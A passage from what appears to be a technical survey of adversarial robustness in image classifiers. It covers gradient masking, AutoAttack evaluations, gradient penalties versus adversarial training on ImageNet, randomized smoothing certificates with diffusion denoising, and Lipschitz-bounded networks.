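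The table compares the three methods using the same symbols as before. The terms for noise and adversarial training are approximations that hold for small σ and ε.

| Method | Term added to the loss at leading order | Where training evaluates the network | Extra passes per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise injection | $\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ for squared error | At random points around each example | None |
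| Adversarial training | $\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert_{p^*}$ | At the worst point found within ε of each example | One forward and one backward pass per search step, so seven of each for seven-step PGD |
| Stochastic Lipschitz penalty | $\frac{\psi}{VN}\lVert J\rVert_F^2$ on average, for $z=2$ | At each example itself | $K$ backward passes for the input gradients, and a longer final backward pass |

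## Tests under standard attacks on larger models

Robust accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the true value, and the overestimate is larger when the attack is poorly suited to the network. Gradient penalties make this a particular concern because they shrink the gradients that most attacks follow.

### How a fragile network can pass a test

The gradient masking seen in single-step training can also come from a network's design. If a network rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before processing the image, its output changes only in jumps, so the input gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD stays where it started. The harmful perturbations still exist, and an attacker can find them by keeping the rounding in the forward pass and leaving it out when computing the gradient. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Smooth Adversarial Training* that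 masking gives no robustness against an attacker who uses such a differentiable approximation.

According to *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that many published defences relied on masking and that stronger attacks could get around them. Brau and colleagues similarly report that defences that transform or denoise the input worked against the attacks known at the time, but that stronger or merely better-tuned attacks later weakened them.

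High confidence can also mask gradients. With two classes, let $m$ be the margin of the correct class and $g$ the input gradient of that margin. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then has length

$$\frac{\|g\|}{1+e^{m}}.$$

For $m=1$ this is about $0.27\,\|g\|$. Multiplying both scores by 20 does not move the decision boundary, but it reduces the length to about $4\times10^{-8}\,\|g\|$. In single-precision arithmetic the probability of the correct class then rounds to exactly 1, so its term drops out of the gradient and PGD may follow a wrong direction. In principle, training could therefore satisfy a penalty on the loss gradient by making the network overconfident. An attack that uses the scores directly instead of the cross-entropy loss avoids the rounding problem.

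Even ordinary ReLU networks mask their gradients slightly. Xie and colleagues attacked ImageNet networks with single-step PGD and replaced ReLU's derivative with a smooth one only in the attacker's backward pass. This change lowered accuracy from 16.9% to 12.9% for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and from 48.7% to 48.0% for an adversarially trained one.

### AutoAttack and adaptive attacks

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other a loss computed from the network's scores. The third looks for the nearest point of the decision boundary. The fourth, the Square attack, tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help the attack. It uses only the network's outputs, so masked gradients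 do not affect it. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that when Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published defences, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and by more than 30 percentage points in eight cases.

Accuracy can be much lower under AutoAttack than under PGD even when a defence does not collapse. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) proposes a single-step training method that avoids catastrophic overfitting through its choice of norm. On CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, a wide residual network trained this way had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. Plain FGSM training gave the highest clean accuracy of the four methods compared, 84.89%, but 0.00% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, the FGSM-trained network reached 61.58%.

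AutoAttack can miss errors too. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, therefore lists next to the AutoAttack result the lowest robust accuracy anyone has demonstrated. One defence replaces the usual activation with a rule that keeps only the largest values in each layer. AutoAttack left it with 18.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but running two of AutoAttack's component attacks with more restarts reduced this to 7.40%. An adaptive attack, designed for one particular defence, left another network of this type with 0.16% accuracy. A different defence was built from an existing network, and perturbations computed on that network reduced the defence's accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%.

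An adaptive attack can also fail because of a simple mistake. Khan and colleagues at first had their attack maximise the whole training loss, including the Lipschitz penalty. The penalty weakened the attack and made the network look much more robust than it was.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Most earlier studies found gradient penalties inconclusive or uncompetitive with adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tested the idea again on Swin-B, a medium-sized vision transformer. They started from ordinary pretrained weights and trained for 100 epochs on unperturbed ImageNet photographs with the loss

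$$0.8\,\ell(x)+1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{s}\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1,\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{4}{255}.$$

Here $s=0.225$ is the standard deviation by which the preprocessing divides the pixel values. Apart from an overall factor, the expression is the first-order formula for adversarial training against an L∞ attack, with ε raised from 4/255 to 6/255. The comparison is therefore between penalising the linear estimate of the worst loss and searching for the worst loss itself. The search used three-step PGD with what was then the leading training recipe. The table gives clean accuracy, AutoAttack results at three perturbation sizes, and the time per batch on the same eight graphics cards.

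| Training | Clean | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at 4/255 and took 63% as long. The gap in robust accuracy was 0.4 points at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues caution that the gap at small perturbations might be larger if the adversarial training had used a smaller ε. They also used 100-step PGD to test perturbations of up to 32/255, and the gap stayed below 10 points.

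FGSM training is a natural comparison because it also needs only one input gradient per update. On the same architecture, the FGSM-trained network collapsed after epoch 43. At epoch 57 it still classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but only 9.78% under 100-step PGD. Just before the collapse, it was already slightly less robust than the penalised network, which never collapsed.

Increasing the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4, with a matching reduction in the weight of the classification loss, raised robust accuracy further to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy to about 76.2%. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to the loss weights on an easier task. With fixed standard weights, its regularised training improved robustness but lowered test accuracy by 1 to 2 points. Keeping the classification loss and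 the penalty at roughly the same scale restored test accuracy to 99.53%, on par with the original network.

#### Does the penalty mask gradients?

The penalty makes the loss gradient small, so an obvious objection is gradient masking. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for this on the penalised Swin-B. Its accuracy was 54% under 100-step PGD, not far above the 51.58% under AutoAttack. Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding attacks with other losses raised it by 0.08. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network would be expected to do better than direct ones if the penalised network's own gradients were misleading, but they did clearly worse, leaving 63.59% accuracy. Accuracy also fell smoothly towards zero as ε grew, as it must for any classifier under a working attack.

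In their smaller experiment on CIFAR-10, moving from PGD to AutoAttack reduced robust accuracy by 7.1 points for the penalised network and 6.8 points for the adversarially trained one, so the weaker PGD attack did not noticeably favour the penalised network. These tests did not include a new attack designed for the penalty, but AutoAttack uses a gradient-free search and a loss other than the one whose gradient the penalty shrinks, so a large overestimate of robustness seems unlikely.

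#### Where the remaining gap comes from

As the cliff example showed, a penalty at the training images may not prevent the surface from changing abruptly just beside them. Measurements on ImageNet validation images suggest that this happened only to a small extent. The average L2 length of the loss gradient was 28.7 for the ordinary network and 0.31 for both robust ones. The largest curvature in any direction averaged about a million for the ordinary network, 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with adversarial training. The penalty reduced the curvature almost as much as adversarial training did, although it contains no second derivative.

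Along the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature of the penalised network rose faster with distance from the image than those of the adversarially trained one, and its loss ended up higher. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also measured the mean squared departure from linearity between random points within 4/255 of an image. It was $3.6\times10^{-3}$ for the ordinary network, $1.9\times10^{-5}$ with the penalty and $0.8\times10^{-5}$ with adversarial training. These results are expected if the penalty flattens the surface at the images themselves and the search in adversarial training also flattens it further out.

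If so, evaluating the penalty away from the clean images should help, and it did, slightly. Fine-tuning the penalised network for 10 epochs with Gaussian noise (σ = 4/255) raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Adding the penalty at adversarial inputs, in a single epoch of fine-tuning, gave 56.49%, compared with 56.12% for adversarial training alone, and lowered clean accuracy from 77.20% to 76.62%. Longer training might have had a larger effect. On this evidence, though, the penalty is mainly a substitute for the adversarial search that needs less computation, and adds little when the two are combined. The gain is smaller than the schematic by Woods and colleagues suggests, since it shows the penalty making the surface visibly smoother than adversarial training alone does.

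Walker and colleagues also combined PGD training with a penalty, in their case on the Jacobian. With a weak penalty, the Jacobians still grew during training, and forcing them towards zero hurt performance. In their theory, this happens because a classifier that is exactly flat at its training examples has smaller margins.

#### The direction of the gradient

The robust networks' gradients differed from the ordinary network's in direction as well as length. In the ordinary Swin-B, large gradients tended to fall on flat parts of the photograph, with a correlation of −0.44 between the logarithms of gradient size and edge strength. In both robust networks the correlation was +0.57, so large gradients tended to fall on edges.

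To find out whether this pattern is only a by-product of robustness, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network to align the gradient of a class score with the edges of the image, without limiting the gradient's length. The network reached 76.80% accuracy on clean images and 35.02% under AutoAttack, where adversarial training's accuracy was higher and this network achieved about 60% of it. Training never converged when they aligned the gradient of the loss instead. It did converge when they aligned the absolute values of the score gradient, but the gradient then flipped sign rapidly across the image and the network was not robust.

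### The activation function and the older verdicts

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the earlier disappointing results mainly to ReLU. They tested this on a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network for ImageNet. They made two copies and replaced every ReLU with a smooth activation, GELU in one and SiLU in the other. They briefly fine-tuned all three versions and then trained each with both methods for 50 epochs. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

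| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: robust | Adversarial: clean | Adversarial: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Changing from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty and 1 point with adversarial training, which shrank the gap between the methods from 25 points to under 3. This fits the earlier observation that the penalty gives the biases of a ReLU network no gradient. Adversarial training avoids this problem because its loss depends on the network's outputs, not their derivatives.

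The older verdicts therefore seem to have depended partly on ReLU. They may also have depended on the optimiser, since at this penalty strength even the smooth networks needed an adaptive method such as Adam and a very small initial learning rate to train. The ReLU network's clean accuracy of 17% means the penalty was too strong for it. A weaker penalty would presumably have done less damage and given some robustness, so the experiment does not show that gradient penalties are useless with ReLU.

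Xie and colleagues found a much larger benefit of smooth activations for adversarial training. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs against single-step PGD at 4/255. Replacing ReLU with SiLU raised accuracy under 200-step PGD from 33.0% to 42.3% and clean accuracy by 0.9 points. To find the source of the gain, they kept ReLU in the forward pass and used a smooth derivative in the backward pass. This added 1.5 points of robust accuracy when they used it to strengthen the training attacks, 2.8 points when they used it to improve the weight updates, and 3.9 points when they used it for both.

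The two studies differ in training length, starting weights, the training attack and the final test, so it is hard to say why one gain is 9 points and the other 1 or 2. The number of search steps explains little by itself, because a second PGD step improved Xie and colleagues' ReLU network by only 0.6 points. Smooth activations helped adversarial training in both studies, so a fair comparison should use them with both methods.

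The penalty does less well on CIFAR-10. With a small residual network at 8/255, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy with the penalty, against 69.81% and 42.05% with adversarial training. They point to the penalty's higher clean accuracy, but their adversarial baseline was weak. A network of the same type from *Fast is better than free*, trained with a single-step attack, beats the penalised network on both measures, with 83.34% clean and 43.21% robust accuracy listed on RobustBench.

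### Adversarial training with more data

Nearly all the leading entries on RobustBench use adversarial training. The table shows its progress on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ limit of 8/255, as listed on the leaderboard in April 2026. All six models are wide residual networks, and the two numbers in each name give depth and width.

| Year | Network | Added synthetic images | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
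| 2018 | 34-10, Mądry and colleagues | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 34-20, Rice and colleagues | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

An ordinarily trained network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. The three networks of size 70-16 differ in their recipes as well as their data, but synthetic images account for much of the gain. The clearest evidence comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), in which Wu, Song and colleagues trained the same vision transformer with different mixtures of real and generated images. With the CIFAR-10 training set alone, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy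 under 40-step PGD. With 90% generated images, the figures were 94.40% and 73.77%. This agrees with the work on robust overfitting, since additional images constrain the decision surface at many more places.

Wu and colleagues trained a larger transformer for longer and report 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack. This would be a new record, but the result is not in RobustBench's April list, where someone else might have tested it further. Further tests matter at this level because one network on the list had 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack until an attack using approximate gradients reduced it to 73.10%.

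Scaling up is unlikely to close the rest of the gap soon. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and predicted that robust accuracy on this benchmark would level off near 90%, and only with an impractical amount of computing. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the best entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

The CIFAR-10 list also includes a few defences that regularise derivatives. One that regularises curvature reaches 38.50% robust accuracy, and one that encourages the loss to be locally linear reaches 52.84%, more than Mądry and colleagues' network. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks*, which shapes the Jacobian, has 93.79% clean and 0.26% robust accuracy. Regularising derivatives may therefore give substantial robustness or almost none, and one cannot tell which from the clean accuracy.

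### Noise under attack and on everyday corruptions

No network on the CIFAR-10 list was trained with Gaussian noise alone, and most direct tests of noise training use weaker attacks. *May the Noise be with you* (2023) trained networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 with noise of several strengths and reports that they were more accurate under PGD than ordinary networks. Clean accuracy fell as the noise grew, much as it does in adversarial training as ε grows. PGD was the only attack used, so these tests can't rule out masking.

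*Towards Efficient Data-Centric Robust Machine Learning with Noise-based Augmentation* (2022) compared noise with adversarial perturbations more directly, by training on sets of 50,000 images with one kind of modification per set. Training with PGD perturbations gave the best results on adversarial images, while salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, gave the best results on corrupted images. Gaussian noise gave the most even results across the test sets and the best combined score. FGSM perturbations were not competitive with PGD perturbations of the same size.

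This difference arises because the two kinds of test measure different things. Ford and colleagues explain that a test with random corruption measures the volume of the error region under the noise distribution, while an adversarial test checks whether the region reaches into a small neighbourhood of the image. In a two-dimensional slice through one image's surroundings, the errors they found with noise and with PGD belonged to the same connected region, and the PGD error was closer to the image. Noise training can shrink such a region considerably without moving its nearest edge very far. Even among corruptions, noise training helps with only some types, as their results for fog and altered contrast showed.

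#### A Lipschitz penalty on random neighbours

Khan and colleagues tested a method halfway between noise injection and a Lipschitz penalty. For each training image they draw one noisy copy $x+\xi$ and add the penalty

$$\max\!\big(0,\;\|\phi(x)-\phi(x+\xi)\|^2-L^2\|\xi\|^2\big),$$

where φ is the output of the network just before its final layer and $L$ is the desired Lipschitz constant. With $L=0$ this is the stability-training term, applied to an inner layer. They chose $L=0.032$, and the training curves were almost the same as with $L=0$, so their experiments are in effect a test of stability training under attack. They used small ReLU networks with three kinds of final layer: an ordinary linear one, a support vector machine, and one that assigns each image to the class of the nearest learned prototype.

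On MNIST, a network with the penalty and a prototype layer kept about 53% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.2, while all the networks without the penalty fell to nearly zero. The penalty did not reduce clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the clean accuracy of a network with a linear final layer by 2.7 points and clearly helped only against small perturbations. In networks with a prototype layer, the smallest successful L2 perturbations found by an attack had the same average length, 0.194, with and without the penalty. On Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes, the penalty lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points with a linear layer, which Khan and colleagues attribute to slower convergence. They conclude that with a linear final layer the penalty gives almost no benefit beyond MNIST.

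After training on CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs still violated the constraint, and the average stretch over random directions was 0.081, about 2.5 times the desired limit. The network has 3,072 inputs and 64 values in the inner layer, so if it is roughly linear near an image, the stretch in the worst direction is between 7 and 55 times the average. Khan and colleagues therefore present their results as measurements under particular attacks, not as guarantees. They did not include an adversarially trained network, so the experiment cannot show how much of the benefit of searching for the worst neighbours can be had from random ones.

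## Guaranteed robustness: randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A certificate is a calculation on the trained network which proves that no perturbation below a stated size changes its prediction for a particular input. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, since an input without a certificate may still be robust, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

### What a certificate proves

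A certificate proves that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, if a network confidently mistakes a ship for a plane, a certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake for every input in the certified neighbourhood. Certified accuracy therefore counts a test image only if the answer is correct as well as stable. For a new image without a label, the user learns how far the answer is stable but not whether it is right.

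A classifier can be certifiable without being robust. For example, the distance from an image to a linear classifier's decision boundary has a simple exact formula, but that distance may be tiny. Conversely, an adversarially trained network may withstand every known attack even though there is no way to prove that it will withstand a new one.

None of the three training methods provides a proof of robustness by itself. Noise training and adversarial training can both miss harmful inputs near an example, and a gradient penalty limits the slope only at the training images. A certificate needs a limit on how much the network's scores can change anywhere within the stated distance of a new image.

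For a small ReLU network, software can determine exactly whether an input is robust by writing the network as a system of constraints and searching for a violation. The problem is NP-complete, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter report in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had yet worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Larger networks need a conservative method, which may fail to certify a robust input but should never certify a fragile one. Researchers have applied two such methods, randomized smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks, to ImageNet.

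### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier $f$ into a new classifier

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\mathbb{P}_{\xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],$$

which returns the class that $f$ gives most often for noisy copies of $x$. Let $p_A$ be the probability of that class and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer under every perturbation with an L2 norm below

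$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With two classes, $p_B=1-p_A$ and the radius is simply $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size and design.

#### Why the vote gives a worst-case guarantee

Suppose σ = 0.5 and $f$ classifies 99% of the noisy copies of an image as "cat". The classifier adds the noise after an attacker has moved the image by δ, so the attacker can shift the centre of the distribution of noisy copies but cannot choose any individual copy.

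The 1% of errors do the most harm if they all lie at the far end of the cloud in the direction of δ, because the shift raises their probability most there. The worst possible base classifier is thus a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Even with this classifier, the share of "cat" answers after the shift is

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(0.99)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{0.5}\right).$$

That is 91% after a shift of 0.5 and 63% after a shift of 1.0. It falls to 50% at a shift of about 1.16, which is the radius $R$.

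Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance from an image to an ordinary network's nearest error. Their estimate can be too high or too low when the network is nonlinear, but for $g$ the formula gives a guaranteed minimum distance, because no base classifier with the same error rate under noise can do worse than the linear one.

The guarantee covers the vote but not $f$ itself, which may misclassify a narrow region right beside the image. An attacker who moves the image into that region fools $f$, but nearly all the noisy copies around the new position still land outside it, so the vote stays the same. Behaviour that is only good on average can therefore protect against the worst perturbation.

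Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee of this kind, and Li, Chen and colleagues proved a stronger one. Cohen and colleagues then showed that their own guarantee cannot be improved without more information about $f$, because for any perturbation longer than $R$, there is a base classifier with the same $p_A$ and $p_B$ for which the perturbation changes the vote.

#### Calculating a radius

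Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. The network first classifies a small batch of noisy copies of the input to find the most common class. It then classifies a fresh, much larger batch, often of 100,000 copies, to count how often that class comes up. This count gives a lower bound on $p_A$ that holds with high probability, usually 99.9%, and the theorem remains valid with the bound in place of $p_A$.

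If 99,000 of 100,000 copies come out as "cat", the bound is about 0.989. With $\Phi^{-1}(0.989)\approx2.29$ and σ = 0.5, the certified radius is

$$R\approx0.5\times2.29\approx1.145,$$

only slightly below the 1.16 for an exactly known probability of 99%.

The number of copies also limits the largest radius the method can certify. If all 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.99993 and the radius is about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies, the largest radius is about 3.2σ.

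Classifying an image without calculating its radius takes far fewer copies, perhaps ten. The classifier compares the counts of the two leading classes and abstains if chance could explain the difference.

#### Computing time and the choice of σ

The large batch makes certification slow. In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured about 3 minutes per ImageNet image for plain randomized smoothing. Researchers therefore tend to certify at most 1,000 ImageNet test images, which gives their results a standard error of up to 1.6 percentage points.

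For a given $p_A$, the radius is proportional to σ. But a larger σ makes the noisy copies harder to recognise, which lowers $p_A$ and the accuracy on unmodified images. Training the base classifier on images with the same noise helps, so randomized smoothing normally uses noise injection during training.

The formula for the radius does not contain the number of pixels, but larger images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of pixels in a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise, so a classifier that does not need the finest detail can tolerate a σ four times as large at the higher resolution.

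Cohen and colleagues trained ImageNet networks with noise at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The best certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 49%, from the network with σ = 0.25, whose clean accuracy was 67%. At radius 1 it was 37% with σ = 0.5, and at radius 3 it was 12% with σ = 1.0. Clean accuracy fell to 57% and 44% respectively. (For radius 2, their summary table lists σ = 0.5 and 57% clean accuracy. This appears to be a slip, because even 100,000 unanimous copies at σ = 0.5 certify a radius of only 1.9. A later comparison lists 44%.)

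An L2 perturbation of length 1 could change a single colour value from 0 to 255, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet image, it would change each value by less than one step. Noise vectors at σ = 0.5 have a length of about 194, so the certified perturbations are much smaller than the noise used to certify them, as expected from the earlier result that random noise rarely points in a harmful direction.

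### Better base classifiers

The guarantee holds for any base classifier $f$, so most later work has tried to find one that is more often right under noise, using either adversarial training or denoising.

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) presents a method usually called *SmoothAdv*, which trains on adversarial examples for the vote rather than for a single run of the network. It searches for a perturbation that lowers the average performance over many noisy copies of an image, then adds fresh noise to the perturbed image for training. On CIFAR-10 this raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 43.0% to 57.6%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at about 75%. The adversarial search therefore enlarges the radii that the noise makes it possible to guarantee.

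Denoising makes the noisy copies easier to classify. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a standard classifier with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators. During training, a diffusion model receives mixtures

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\;\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

of an image and Gaussian noise, and learns to recover the image. Dividing by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ gives the image plus noise of variance $\sigma^2=(1-\alpha_t)/\alpha_t$. One therefore only has to look up the stage $t$ that matches the desired σ. On the denoiser's own scale, for example, σ = 0.5 corresponds to $\alpha_t=0.8$.

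Each noisy copy passes through the denoiser once and then through the classifier, and the votes are counted as before. The denoiser and classifier together are a new $f$, so the theorem applies without retraining. Image generators run the denoiser hundreds of times, but Carlini and colleagues found that a single run gave the classifier better images. They suggest that all the available information about the original image is already present at the first run, and that each later run adds a little new noise and can only lose some of that information.

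The table compares the three approaches on ImageNet. Each cell gives certified accuracy, with clean accuracy in brackets. The SmoothAdv value at radius 1 comes from Emmanouilidis and colleagues, who list no clean accuracy for it.

| L2 radius | Noise training (Cohen and colleagues) | SmoothAdv | Diffusion denoising (Carlini and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 56% (65%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
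| 1.0 | 37% (57%) | 45% | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 1.5 | 29% (57%) | 37% (54%) | 38.1% (77.1%) |
| 2.0 | 19% (44%) | 27% (40%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3.0 | 12% (44%) | 20% (40%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

Denoising helps most at small radii. Carlini and colleagues claim better results than any earlier certified defence up to radius 2, but their table lists an ensemble method with slightly higher certified accuracy than theirs at radius 1.5 (39.8%) and radius 2 (30.4%). The ensemble reaches 23.4% at radius 3. With σ = 1 and the 10,000 noisy copies that Carlini and colleagues drew per image, certifying radius 3 requires the network to assign the same class to all but at most three copies.

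The comparison also favours denoising for reasons unrelated to the method. The classifier has 305 million parameters and the denoiser 552 million, and the system used additional training data, unlike nearly all the other entries. Part of the gain therefore comes from a stronger classifier. This is still a practical advantage of randomized smoothing, which can use a better network as soon as one exists.

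Emmanouilidis and colleagues report that DensePure, which runs the denoising process several times per noisy copy, certifies 67.0% of ImageNet images at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2. They measured 36 minutes per image for DensePure and 26 minutes for the method of Carlini and colleagues. At 26 minutes per image, one machine would need almost two and a half years to certify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. *DiffSmooth* (2023) replaces the repeated denoising with several classifications around each denoised image, which takes less compute.

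According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), the diffusion model used for denoising misestimates the noise, so the denoised images differ systematically from the classifier's training images. The paper reports new best certified accuracies on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet after training the classifier to withstand this shift. Carlini and colleagues had already raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 63.0% to 65.5% by fine-tuning on denoised images. Diffusion denoising remains a common starting point, for instance in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which looks for alternatives to one global noise level.

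### The certificate from a Lipschitz constant

The guarantee for the vote follows from a Lipschitz bound. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a class under noise, then $\Phi^{-1}(p(x))$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the image, however irregular the base classifier is. The difference between two such values has a constant of at most 2/σ, and dividing the gap between the top two classes by 2/σ gives Cohen and colleagues' radius. Smoothing limits the steepness of the decision surface by averaging, while a Lipschitz-bounded network builds the limit into its layers and needs no noise or voting.

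Suppose that the vector of scores $F(x)$ has a known Lipschitz constant $L$ in the L2 norm. A perturbation δ changes this vector by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The difference between two scores is the product of $F$ with a vector that has one entry of +1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference can change by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. If $M$ is the margin between the highest and the second-highest score, no perturbation shorter than

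$$\frac{M}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

can change the answer. This is the margin condition from the first section, solved for the perturbation size. Both scores come from one ordinary run of the network.

Brau and colleagues illustrate the role of $L$ with one CIFAR-10 image and two networks. An ordinary residual network had a margin of 10.2 at the image, but the margin fell to zero only about 0.07 away from it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

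#### Why the product of layer norms is too large

For an ordinary network, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is nearly useless as a bound. Szegedy and colleagues' figures for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000, so even a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.000009.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants assumes that each layer receives its input in the direction that it stretches most. For example, if one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4. But together the two layers leave every input unchanged, so their actual constant is 1. In a deep network, the overestimates from such mismatches multiply across layers.

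Shrinking every layer until its constant is at most 1 keeps the product of the constants at most 1, but it can also remove useful information. A matrix whose largest stretching factor is 1 may shrink most other directions, so useful differences between images fade from layer to layer. If 32 layers in a row each shrink a difference to 0.9 of its size, only about 3% of it remains. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product of the constants is exactly 1 and the linear layers lose no information.

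#### Building layers with a constant of 1

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, push each weight matrix $W$ towards orthogonality with a penalty on

$$\|W^\top W-I\|_F^2.$$

Gradient descent on this penalty alone, with a suitable step size, replaces each stretching factor $s$ with $s\,(1+\tfrac12(1-s^2))$. A factor of 0.8 becomes 0.944 after one step and 0.995 after two. But each update for the classification loss also moves the matrix away from orthogonality, and training has time for only a few correction steps per update. The constant is therefore close to 1, but this is not guaranteed.

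Later layer designs meet the constraint by construction. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the network uses an orthogonal matrix computed from it, such as $\exp(\theta-\theta^\top)$. In two dimensions, $\theta-\theta^\top$ contains a single free number $t$, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle $t$, which preserves length whatever the value of $t$. For convolutions, several methods apply the same idea to each spatial frequency separately, which takes considerably more computation.

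ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1 but discards negative values, so many of these networks use activation functions that preserve length, such as sorting pairs of values or taking absolute values. Attention, the central operation of transformers, multiplies the input by weights that depend on the same input, so its slope has no upper limit over the whole input space. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

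A constant of 1 is of little use unless the margins are large. Ordinary training can enlarge a margin just by scaling up the scores, but a fixed Lipschitz constant blocks that route. The loss function then has to ask for the margin explicitly, for example with the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon-M\big),$$

where $M$ is now the correct score minus the highest wrong one. The penalty is zero exactly when the network classifies the training image correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

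### LipNeXt on ImageNet

Lipschitz-bounded networks long performed poorly on ImageNet, and most had no more than about 32 million parameters. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled them to two billion. It updates the orthogonal matrices directly, without the auxiliary matrix θ. Each update multiplies a matrix by the exponential of a small matrix $A$ with $A=-A^\top$, which keeps the result orthogonal. Because $A$ is small, the first three to five terms of the exponential series $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\dots$ are usually accurate enough, and a correction after each epoch removes the accumulated error.

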